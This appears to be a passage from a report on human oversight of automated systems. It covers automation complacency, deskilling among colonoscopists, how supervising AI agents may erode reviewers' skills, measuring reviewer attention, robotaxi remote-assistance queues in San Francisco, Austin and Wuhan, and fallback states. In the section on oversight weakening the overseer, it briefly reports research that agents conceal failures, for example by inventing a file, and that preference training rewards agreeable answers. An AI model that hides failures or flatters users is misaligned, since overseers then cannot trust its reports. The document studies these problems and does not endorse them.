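An operator who could handle a failure may never notice it. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation complacency affects both experts and novices, mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. Simple practice did not remove it, and training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system even when other evidence contradicts it.

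Checking a reliable system less often is partly sensible. If it is right 999 times in 1,000, most checks will find nothing wrong, and the operator has other work to do. Her mistake is to stop considering how bad the rare error could be. She has probably never seen one, so she can't rely on her own experience to remind her.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a 2016 test of Tesla's Autopilot driving system by the company's president, Jon McNeill. He knew better than most drivers that the system needed supervision, yet he wrote that he had become so comfortable that he missed motorway exits while absorbed in e-mails and calls. He admitted that this was not a recommended use. The first fatal American crash involving Autopilot came within weeks.

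Some people who supervise automation keep paying attention. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier research on partly automated cars as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more, but others did not.

An organisation's rules also affect how much its staff rely on a system. Kahn and colleagues compare two American air defence systems. The Army's policies for Patriot favoured the system's output, while the Navy's for AEGIS favoured the crew's judgement. Both approaches led to harm, in the Navy's case through a bias against the automation. Staff therefore need to know which kinds of case a system handles badly, because teaching them to distrust it doesn't solve the problem.

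### Colonoscopy without the AI

Most of these experiments were too short to show whether people lose skills they already had. The best-known evidence on this comes from Polish doctors who perform colonoscopies, using a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that the same 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four centres introduced it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the change and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage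 points, or about 10 to 68 patients.

The study was observational, so it can't prove that AI caused the fall. The two groups of patients may have differed, and detection may have changed with the season or for some other reason. Adjusting for several known differences did not remove the association. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI over the same months.

Rogelberg (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the research, was surprised by the result and speculated that overreliance was part of the reason. Three months seems a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. The doctors may instead have become used to waiting for the AI to point adenomas out. If so, a short period without AI might restore their performance, whereas a real loss of skill would need retraining. The figures can't show which explanation is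 correct.

The review's search found no other study with direct evidence of this kind of skill loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian trial from 2026, was designed to add some. According to its introduction, recent studies in ordinary practice have also cast doubt on how much the AI helps while it is on. A hospital deciding whether to accept some loss of skill therefore needs its own figures for how much skill its staff lose and how much the AI helps them.

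### The argument that oversight weakens the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's irony to AI agents. A person who uses an agent usually also has to supervise it by following its plan, judging each step as an expert would, and foreseeing side effects, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that this supervision weakens the skills it requires, because people cope by taking shortcuts, practise the underlying work less, become worse at judging it, and then depend on the shortcuts even more.

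There is reasonable evidence that people take these shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues on experienced developers who supervised coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers measured the effect more directly, and found that they caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts. But this decline occurred within a session, and a night's sleep might have reversed it.

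There is less evidence of lasting damage to overseers. Much of it concerns people who used AI to do a task, such as writers who showed weaker connections between brain regions while composing essays with a language model. Writing an essay differs from supervising an agent, and people whose brains work less hard during a task have not necessarily lost any ability. Some of the other evidence comes from developers who report feeling bored and distant from their code. No experiment has yet followed a group of overseers for a year and compared them with similar people who kept doing the work by hand.

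Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback and may treat a user's approval as a sign of success. If a tired overseer approves whatever sounds fluent, training then rewards the agent for confident summaries, simplified plans and fewer interruptions, all of which make the next overseer less likely to find a problem.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 50 are harmful. Alert reviewers approve 10 of the harmful actions, while tired reviewers approve 45. If the developer trains the next version of the agent by rewarding every approved action, the tired reviewers' decisions will teach it that most harmful actions are acceptable.

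Evidence supports parts of this loop. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, users preferred chatbots that agreed with them, and favourably rated some conversations that had left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality. Other work found that agents sometimes conceal failures, for example by inventing a file. But nobody has shown the whole loop, in which careless approvals produce an agent that is harder to supervise. Whether it occurs depends on how developers use approvals in training, and they could break it by independently checking a sample of the approvals.

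### People adapt, tools improve, agents get safer

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn. The two tasks do differ, but Vu and colleagues report that working with automation takes less mental effort as people get used to it, which offers some support for the view that people will adapt. However, lower effort could also mean that reviewers have stopped reading what they are asked to review.

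Better tools might help people who can't adapt on their own. Mitchell and colleagues accept this in part, but argue that people rarely study explanations closely, that explanations can be wrong, and that no display relieves the fatigue of a long session. The evidence on displays is mixed. Vu and colleagues describe a nuclear plant study in which operators supervised better when they could see which automatic components were running and how they worked. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 for an update that added more prominent warnings and checks on the driver, but by April 2024 the regulator was investigating the update.

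Some tools improve safety by replacing human checks. In Anthropic's study, an automated classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did. Mitchell and colleagues include automated checks among their remedies, so they would probably not object. It is still unclear how much an organisation should spend on keeping people alert once software does most of the checking.

The last objection is that agents may become so well aligned with human intentions that they need little oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, that current laws and safety frameworks still require oversight, and that training on human preferences can reward agreeable answers over correct ones. They add that developers increasingly train with feedback from AI instead of people, which weakens human correction. This shift also weakens Mitchell and colleagues' own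 feedback loop, which depends on human approvals.

A safer agent can reduce total harm even if its overseer becomes less attentive. Suppose an agent attempts 50 harmful actions a year and an alert reviewer stops 80% of them, letting 10 through. If a better agent attempts one a year and an inattentive reviewer stops 10%, fewer than one gets through on average. The inattentive reviewer is still a problem if that one action could be much worse than the first agent's 50 combined. The case for keeping people alert therefore depends less on how often the agent fails than on the worst action it is still allowed to take alone.

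### Measuring awareness

Asking staff whether they know what the system is doing tells a manager little, because people who have missed something usually don't know that they missed it. Endsley's method is more reliable. A researcher stops a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions with known answers. The benefits office could do this with a replay of a real night, using one question for each level of situation awareness:

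- Perception: how many payments are waiting?
- Comprehension: why is that number twice last week's?
- Projection: what will happen at 2:45 if nobody acts?

A caseworker who can answer only the question about the number of payments has read the screen without understanding it. The method needs a realistic simulation and interrupts the work, so it suits occasional tests better than daily use. It also measures what people know when they expect a test, which may be more than they know during routine work.

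Even a small team can compare two displays or two ways of working if every member tries both. USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, used this design in an experiment with 24 aviators. Each completed four simulated sessions, one for each combination of clear or opaque display and voluntary or forced handoff to the automation. Because every aviator worked under all four conditions, the results couldn't be skewed by one group having better pilots.

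Records of ordinary work offer an easier way to check whether staff are paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing review time with approval rate. Suppose caseworkers spent six minutes on each case in January and 90 seconds in June, but approved 95% in both months. They may have stopped reading, but they may also have become quicker, or the software may have improved. It helps to check whether difficult cases still take longer than easy ones. If a forty-page claim takes the same 90 seconds as a two-page claim, caseworkers aren't reading all forty pages.

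Mitchell and colleagues warn that such records are a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may use them to judge performance. The records also lose their value once staff change their behaviour to look good in them. A caseworker who knows that fast approvals look bad can open a file, wait a few minutes and approve it without reading it. Planted errors are harder to game because staff have to check the file to find them.

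### What 13 out of 20 tells a manager

Suppose the benefits office hides 20 faulty decisions among a caseworker's normal cases over a month, and she finds 13, a detection rate of 65%. This estimate is imprecise because 20 cases is a small sample. A caseworker who catches only half of such errors on average would still find 13 or more in about one month in eight.

The 95% confidence interval for this result, using Wilson's method, runs from about 43% to 82%. If ten real errors reach her each month, she might miss anywhere from just under two to nearly six of them on average. The office should check whether it could tolerate six missed errors a month, not only the 3.5 expected if she catches 65%.

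The same uncertainty affects comparisons over time. If she finds 9 of 20 the next month, her rate has fallen from 65% to 45%. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in four even if her ability had not changed, so sending her for retraining on that basis would be premature.

Planting more errors narrows the range. It takes about 90 to estimate a rate near 65% to within 10 percentage points, and about 350 to get within 5. The office could reach 100 by combining the results of five caseworkers. If they found 65 between them, the range would be about 55% to 74%. That is precise enough to judge the review process, although the office would learn little about any one caseworker.

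These intervals account only for chance. If the planted errors are more obvious than real ones, the true detection rate is lower, and planting more won't correct that. The best planted errors are real ones that someone discovered late, with the names and dates changed. Planting too many also makes errors seem common, so caseworkers look harder than they otherwise would. The office must also make sure that a planted error that nobody finds can't take effect, for example by having the payment system reject the made-up claims.

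### What it costs to keep people capable

Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies but do not test them. The table compares four of them for a benefits office whose six caseworkers together have 180 hours a week for reviewing. The hours are invented.

| Remedy | How the cost arises | Hours a week | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual practice | Each caseworker decides ten cases a week unaided, taking 24 extra minutes per case | 24 | Mostly indirect |
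| Rotation | Each caseworker changes task twice a day and needs 15 minutes to catch up each time | 15 | Mostly indirect |
| Own view first | Caseworkers record a view on 24 possible fraud cases a day, taking ten extra minutes per case | 20 | Some direct tests |
| Takeover drills | All six spend four half-days a year | 2 | Some direct tests |

Drills are an obvious place to start because they cost little. None of the 18 experiments that Onnasch and colleagues combined let participants experience an automation failure during training, though earlier work had found that doing so affects how people use automation. That effect is consistent with the finding that practice fails to cure complacency, because practice with a system that always works mainly teaches people that it always works. A useful drill therefore includes a wrong answer that looks right, and staff are not told when it will appear.

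Having caseworkers record their own view before they see the software's costs more, but it directly addresses the problem of caseworkers merely agreeing with the software. Mitchell and colleagues cite research suggesting that such methods reduce overreliance and that users tend to dislike them. The office should probably reserve this method for fraud findings, which need prior approval anyway. It would not have helped with Michigan's averaged wages, which led to errors by both staff and software.

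Manual practice is the only one of the four that regularly exercises the whole job, though its effect on day-to-day awareness may be small. In Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, 30 people alternated between manual and automated periods, and the alternation affected their awareness less than the level of automation did. Preserving skill is a better reason for manual practice, and the Polish results justify the precaution. Staff also make 60 decisions a week without the software this way, and comparing these with the software's decisions on the same cases gives the office the independent check that Michigan lacked.

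Rotation has the weakest case as a way to preserve skill, though it should limit fatigue. The Anthropic results suggest moving a reviewer to other work well before the fiftieth prompt. But after each move, the person who takes over has to work out what is going on. Moving people between different AI systems carries a further risk. Kahn and colleagues mention a study in which drivers who began with a more capable automated system carried their trust over to others that might be less capable.

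Together, the four remedies would take 61 of the team's 180 hours, or about a third. An organisation that counts only the salaries it saves by removing operators will overlook this work. The US Navy seems to have made a similar mistake with its highly automated littoral combat ships. The National Academies' *Human-Systems Integration Issues for UASs and Automation Technologies* (2018) reports that Kathy Abbott of the FAA told a workshop the ships needed a larger and more senior staff than the Navy had expected.

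## Staffing a small team that supervises many machines

An organisation that keeps a few operators has to decide how many it needs. The usual measure is the number of machines per person. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, had about 3,000 cars and 70 remote assistants on duty at any time in February 2026, or about 43 cars per assistant, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The number of cars that will need help at the same moment matters more, and the ratio doesn't show it.

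Remote assistance is advice or approval that a person gives from a distance at a machine's request. When a Waymo car's software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a pool of assistants, none of whom is assigned to watch a particular car. One of them answers and then takes the next question, usually from a different car. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares remote assistance for Aurora's driverless trucks to the work of dispatchers who already advise human truck drivers. Some of the work is more urgent. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, an assistant in Michigan called 911 after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, and later directed the car to the kerb.

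Suppose each of the 3,000 cars requests help once every two hours, and each request takes an assistant one minute to answer. These figures are invented because the companies don't publish theirs. At those rates, the fleet sends 25 requests a minute, which keeps about 25 of the 70 assistants busy. If the requests are independent, more than 40 assistants will rarely be busy at once. A manager who looked only at ordinary days might conclude that 70 assistants were far too many.

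But cars' requests for help are not independent when they have the same cause. A power cut, a snowstorm or a faulty map can leave hundreds of cars needing help within minutes.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human assistant that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests at once that the assistants fell behind. Cars waited in the road for answers and added to the traffic jams.

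According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's managers told a city hearing on 2 March 2026 that the cars coped at first, but the backlog grew as the blackout continued into the evening. They said Waymo decided to suspend the service after PG&E's estimates of when power would return proved too optimistic. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's response to incidents, said it had not suspended the service immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that the service resumed a day later.

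The city's emergency staff had trouble reaching Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor contacted Waymo's executives and got through almost at once. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

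The authority counts at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve, including at least two moved by first responders. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports nearly the same count from Waymo, which knew of 62 retrievals by its own roadside staff or tow trucks and two by first responders.

Waymo took longer to agree with the city on the other points. Two days after the blackout, Fortune (2025) quoted a spokesperson saying the company had "closely coordinated" with city officials throughout. At the March hearing, Cooper called its delay in establishing communications unacceptable. Between those two statements, state regulators asked how many cars had stalled and when. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative declined to answer, citing trade secrets, and acknowledged only a "small number of instances"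 in which its cars had obstructed first responders.

Waymo's data, which eventually came out, show 1,593 stoppages, but several accounts misread this as the number of cars. The Transportation Authority writes that "over 1500" robotaxis stalled, and KQED makes the same mistake. A company spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 robotaxis entered the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m., so some must have stalled more than once. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that each stoppage lasted at least two minutes, so together they kept cars standing for at least 53 hours. For the people stuck behind them, this was no better than if 1,593 different cars had stopped.

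Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a failure of the cars' software. That seems mostly right. The cars sent requests for help and waited, as Waymo had designed them to, but the company had not prepared for so many requests at once.

### Working out the queue

Waymo doesn't disclose how often its cars request help, so a calculation can only illustrate how such a queue forms. Suppose 1,000 cars are in the blackout area, and each drives for five minutes before stopping at a dark signal and requesting help. An answer still takes one minute, so 70 assistants can give 70 answers a minute.

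If no car had to wait, each would ask once every six minutes, and together they would send 167 requests a minute. The assistants can't keep up, so a queue forms. It stops growing only when so many cars are stuck in it that the rest send just 70 requests a minute. Each car then gets an answer once every 1,000 ÷ 70 = 14.3 minutes. It spends five of those minutes driving, so the time it stands still for each request is

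1,000 ÷ 70 − 5 ≈ 9.3 minutes.

Answering takes one of those minutes, and waiting takes the other eight or so. At any moment, about 650 of the 1,000 cars are standing still.

Each assistant covers only 14 cars in this example, compared with 43 on the ordinary day. But the team that had plenty of time for 3,000 cars can't keep up with 1,000, because each car now requests help far more often.

The wait would be even longer if the other 2,000 cars kept sending requests at their usual rate. Those requests would occupy about 17 of the 70 assistants, leaving 53 for the blackout, where each request would take nearly 14 minutes. Waymo also assigns a request only to an assistant certified for that type of question, so some of the 70 might be unable to help.

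The result depends heavily on how long an answer takes. In a letter published with Interiano's, Waymo says its cars receive advice on average within "a matter of seconds". If an answer took 20 seconds, 70 assistants could give 210 answers a minute, and the imaginary cars would hardly have to queue.

Waymo's own total also suggests that a shortage of assistants doesn't fully explain the real backlog. At one minute per answer, 70 assistants could handle 7,000 requests in 100 minutes, but Waymo's cars crossed about 7,000 dark signals over many hours. Perhaps most of the requests came in a short burst, answers took much longer than usual, or cars had to send several requests at one junction. Some cars may also have received an answer but been unable to move because of traffic.

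Poor handling of the queue could have made things worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculates that Waymo may have lacked a good way to sort and assign requests, a weakness he has seen elsewhere in the industry. He notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. If an assistant helps the car behind before the car in front, the car behind still can't move.

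### Shortening the wait

The table shows what three changes would achieve in the imaginary blackout. It ignores requests from the rest of the fleet.

| Change | Cars in the area | Assistants | Driving time between requests | Time stopped per request | Cars stopped at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 70 | 5 minutes | 9.3 minutes | 650 |
| Twice the staff | 1,000 | 140 | 5 minutes | 2.1 minutes | 300 |
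| Fewer requests | 1,000 | 70 | 15 minutes | About 1 minute | About 60 |
| Early suspension | 400 | 70 | 5 minutes | About 1 minute | About 70 |

Doubling the staff removes most of the wait, but it is expensive. The company would have to employ another 336 people, each working 35 hours a week, to keep 70 more on duty around the clock. On an ordinary day, 115 of the 140 assistants on duty would have nothing to do.

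Staff on standby would cost less but might arrive too late. If the blackout hit all 1,000 cars at once, about 500 would be waiting within ten minutes. Chinmay Jain, a product manager at Waymo, told the hearing that the company can add assistants as demand rises. Cooper could not say how many the company had added since December.

Reducing the number of requests is much cheaper, and Waymo has done this. Jain said the company can now alert the whole fleet to a regional outage, so cars don't need to send requests at dark signals. One instruction can replace thousands of answers, but Waymo had reasons for requiring those requests, and a mistaken instruction would make every car repeat the same error. A person should therefore approve each instruction for a particular area and a few hours, and try it on a small number of cars first. These instructions also help only with dark signals, and a flood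 or an earthquake would disrupt the cars in other ways.

Suspending the service early works because the wait depends on the number of cars per assistant. Taking half the cars off the road shortens the wait as much as doubling the staff, but the company loses fares instead of paying more salaries. The company has to suspend the service before a queue forms, because a car stuck at a junction can't pull over until an assistant responds, and a car returning to the depot will meet more traffic lights that are out.

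Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told the US Senate that it tracks how busy its assistants are and makes fewer robotaxis available when necessary. The imaginary company could stop accepting passengers whenever 50 of its 70 assistants had been busy for five minutes. That is twice the normal load and would almost never happen by chance, so the rule would seldom interrupt service without a reason.

Answering the most urgent requests first also helps, and it barely delays the others. Suppose 5% of the waiting cars are blocking an emergency vehicle or another robotaxi. If assistants always take these cars first, the wait for them falls from about eight minutes to almost nothing, and the other 95% wait about 26 seconds longer. But the software has to identify the urgent cars, and it may not detect that a car is in an ambulance's way.

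Firefighters and dispatchers can report such a car if someone answers the phone, but the dispatcher in December waited more than 50 minutes. Waymo blamed the slow hotline on the same surge of requests that delayed its cars, so the city lost its means of reporting urgent cases when it most needed it. A hotline should have its own staff, whom the company doesn't move to other work during a surge. From July 2026, a California law known as AB 1777 requires companies to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

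### What seven companies disclosed

On 3 February 2026 Senator Edward Markey sent questions about remote assistance to seven companies that develop or run self-driving vehicles. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), says that all seven refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene. The table summarises other answers. Signal delay is the time information takes to travel one way between vehicle and assistant, in milliseconds (ms).

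| Company | Where the assistants work | Signal delay | Can they drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not disclosed | As a last resort, up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | No, though it has an unused tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph |
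| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 ms | No |

Markey's office criticises Waymo for employing about half of its assistants in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Waymo says that it trains them in American road rules and leaves the most complex emergencies to a team in the United States. Neither side gives figures on whether assistants in the Philippines make more mistakes.

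The signal delay, which the report also treats as a serious risk, may be one for Tesla, because its assistants can take the controls. According to research the report cites, a delay of 300 milliseconds may make remote driving dangerous. A car travelling at 10 mph covers 1.3 metres in that time. The delay hardly matters for a stationary car waiting for advice. Waymo's overseas signals take an extra tenth of a second, while the wait in the imaginary blackout was about eight minutes.

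Markey asked the companies for the average and worst-case time between a vehicle's request and the moment a person starts to deal with it, which would include any time in a queue. The companies did not fully answer. Two months after the blackout, Waymo gave its signal delays and an average total of "a matter of seconds", but no worst case.

A regulator who wants to know whether Waymo's 70 assistants are enough needs the number of requests in the worst hour and the time each one takes. Waymo keeps its request rates secret. It says they would reveal its engineering progress to competitors, and that the raw number means little because the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. This is a fair point about ordinary days, but it doesn't address peak demand. Markey asked for requests per mile or per trip, which are averages, so even a full answer would not have shown whether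 70 assistants were enough. Companies could give regulators the peak figures in confidence.

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey has asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate and is working on legislation.

### The school bus in Austin

The companies' main defence is that assistants advise the vehicle but do not drive it. The vehicle's software stays in control, and the companies say it will reject dangerous advice. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. If nobody answers, Aurora's truck is supposed to do something safe by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

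A mistake in Austin, Texas, shows the limits of this defence. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

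Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the agency has not yet determined the probable cause.

Markey's office asks whether the assistant held an American licence, and whether a slow connection had supplied outdated information. The assistant's location makes a foreign licence an unlikely explanation and rules out a slow overseas connection. A slight delay in the picture would also probably not explain missing a stationary bus with its stop arms extended.

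The report makes a stronger case that the software may not always reject dangerous advice. A car can check a suggested path against its sensor data and reject one that would hit a cyclist. It can't check the answer about the bus in the same way, because it requested help only when it couldn't confidently interpret that data. The assistant never touched the controls, but was still in the loop for that decision because the answer determined whether the car moved.

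Questions like this deserve a stricter rule because a wrong "no" could kill a child, while a wrong "yes" keeps a car waiting a little longer. Waymo could require two assistants to answer "no" separately before the car moves, although the same unclear picture might mislead both.

Remote advice can't explain all of the illegal passes of school buses by Waymo's cars. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes before Waymo recalled its cars in December for a software update. The cars illegally passed school buses again in January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports a further case on 25 March. The NTSB describes a wrong answer from a remote assistant only in the 12 January case.

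The companies' defence also concerns collisions more than obstruction. A car that stops and waits is unlikely to hit anyone, but it can still hold up an ambulance. Mutzenich and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether stopping is appropriate when it leaves a car in a line of traffic, where a remote operator may still have to move it. Smith says a car that pauses in a traffic lane, in a way a human driver would not, is arguably not "level 4", the industry's term for a vehicle that needs no human driver within its permitted area.

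### Joining a scene cold

A driver who comes up behind a school bus has usually been watching the street for some time, but a remote assistant first sees the street when the car sends a request for help. A minute earlier, the assistant may have been looking at a junction in another city. Unlike Bainbridge's plant operators, who came in early to prepare, the assistant can't prepare for a car before its request arrives.

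Remote assistants also tend to get the difficult scenes. Mutzenich and colleagues give examples of things that can confuse the software, such as a trailer shaped like a large dog or a road sign that applies to a parallel road. In 2019, people took over from Waymo's software 110 times during tests in California, and 61 of those cases involved perception problems. People often recognise such things easily, but a remote assistant has to do so from what the car's cameras show.

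Research on ships suggests that joining late itself causes errors. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of ships that can sail under remote supervision. It distinguishes operators who follow the incoming information and decide whether to step in from those who stand by until the system alerts them. Waymo's assistants work in the second way. The review found that unsafe human actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies, which are the only times a standby operator acts. Ship operators usually have more time to respond than car operators, so the problem may be worse on the road.

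The Austin bus shows what an assistant has to grasp, using Endsley's three levels of situation awareness:

- Perception: the vehicle is a school bus, its red lights are flashing and its stop arms are out.
- Comprehension: traffic in both directions must stop on this road, so the drivers going past are breaking the law.
- Projection: if the car moves, a child may step out in front of it.

Four other vehicles had passed the bus by the time the assistant replied. Someone who had just joined might have taken the passing vehicles as a sign that the road was clear, though the NTSB has not explained why the assistant gave that answer.

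A good display can supply some of what the assistant missed. It could replay the ten seconds before the car stopped and show the view in every direction, along with the local rule. Zhang and colleagues recommend that automated systems present the reasons for their decisions and the alternatives. Zoox says its assistants can already see what the car sees and what it intends to do. In the bus case, the most useful addition might have been a line under the "No" button saying that the car would drive past if the assistant chose it.

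Reading all this takes time, which lengthens the queue. If each answer in the imaginary blackout took 75 seconds instead of 60, the 70 assistants could give only 56 answers a minute, and each request would take nearly 13 minutes instead of nine. Waymo measures its assistants on correctness and speed, so they may rush during a surge, as code reviewers with a backlog do. A planner should base staffing on the time a careful answer takes, and take cars off the road when the queue grows.

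## Stopping the system and restoring it

Suspending a robotaxi service early can keep a queue from forming, but many faults start without warning. The platform then needs a fallback state, the condition a system enters when it cannot continue normally. Switching everything off is usually a safe fallback for a factory press, which is dangerous only when it moves. In other systems, a shutdown can harm people who depend on the service, and a stopped machine can block other people's way.

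### Choosing a fallback state

Suppose the software at the imaginary benefits office starts miscalculating payments. The office handles 4,000 claims a week, and nobody knows yet how many payments are wrong. The office has five possible fallback states (the times are invented).

| Fallback state | What the office does | Who suffers | Tolerable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | Pays nobody | Everyone due a payment | One day |
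| Partial stop | Holds only the payments that differ sharply from last month's | People whose circumstances really changed | One week |
| Reduced service | Pays existing claimants but decides no new claims | New claimants | Two weeks |
| Last safe setting | Repeats last month's payments | People whose needs have grown | One month |
| Manual running | Has caseworkers decide every claim | Most claimants, who have to wait | A few days |

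Manual running on its own is almost the same as stopping completely. Six caseworkers with 180 hours a week between them, who need half an hour per claim, can decide only 360 claims, or 9% of the total. Manual running works better if the office repeats last month's payments for most people and has the caseworkers spend their time on those whose circumstances have changed.

As with response times, the office should plan for the slowest plausible repair. If that repair would take three days, a full stop is unacceptable, because it is tolerable for only one day.

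The system must also be able to reach the fallback state using only the parts that still work. Repeating last month's payments, for example, requires a copy of the payment list that the fault can't have altered. Returning to an earlier setting isn't always safe either. Knight Capital increased its losses when it went back to its old code.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

An outage at Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, shows what can happen when a whole fleet enters its fallback state at once. At 8:57 p.m., police in Wuhan began to receive reports of robotaxis blocking the roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* quotes a traffic officer who counted at least 100. Police said nobody was injured. The doors opened,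 but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours.

One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated stretch of the city's Third Ring Road when his robotaxi stopped abruptly. Wang reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that the app still showed his trip as active and that customer service did not answer. After about half an hour, a recorded voice in the car blamed a "network issue". Online videos showed that other vehicles had hit some stopped robotaxis from behind.

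Police attributed the stoppage to a system failure. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central system than suffered a fault in their driving software. A press column published 100 days later, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives the same explanation and adds that the lost connection triggered a "minimum risk" strategy, which made each car stop where it was. The column cites no official finding, so this explanation is probable but not established.

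If the explanation is right, the cars did what Baidu had designed them to do. Stopping in the lane is tolerable when one car loses its connection, because other drivers can go around it. Suppose each of 1,000 cars loses its connection for one hour a year. If these outages happen at different times, there is rarely more than one stopped car, but if they all happen in the same hour, 1,000 cars block the roads together. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) cites analysts who suspected that the "safe stop" had been designed without accounting for large-scale failures.

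Zhu said the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. At least one apparently could have done so, since Lu's car left the main carriageway once its SOS system responded. A car without remote help may park in a bad place, but software that can drive a whole trip should usually be able to pull over. Baidu could reserve stopping in the lane for cars whose sensors or brakes have failed.

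According to the column, passengers also couldn't get effective help through the SOS button or the phone on the rear-seat screen, and traffic police had to rescue people. If those devices used the connection that had failed, the fault that stranded passengers also prevented them from reporting it. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars could still reach an assistant, though they had to queue.

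Regulators responded within weeks. *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times based on unnamed sources, says that three agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review their own safety monitoring. China also stopped issuing new licences, so companies could not add cars or expand to other cities. Apollo Go's customer service told Wang that the Wuhan service had resumed, but Bloomberg's sources said it was suspended. According to the July column, most of the cars were still parked under covers. San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, reports that authorisations were back in force by 23 July.

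The most relevant change for anyone designing a fallback state is a mandatory national standard that its drafters sent for approval in June. Under the standard, as the column describes it, a vehicle whose communications are unstable or whose remote assistance has failed must work out a reasonable response itself rather than leave the problem to a remote assistant.

### Who or what may trigger a stop

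People usually don't need to be sure that something is wrong before they stop a system, though doubt often makes them hesitate. Suppose that halting the benefits office's payment run for an hour costs $5,000 in overtime, while letting a faulty run go out costs $200,000. Halting is cheaper on average whenever the chance of a real fault exceeds 5,000 ÷ 200,000, or 2.5%. An engineer who waits until she is 90% certain waits far too long. She needs the authority to stop the run alone and an assurance that nobody will punish her for a false alarm.

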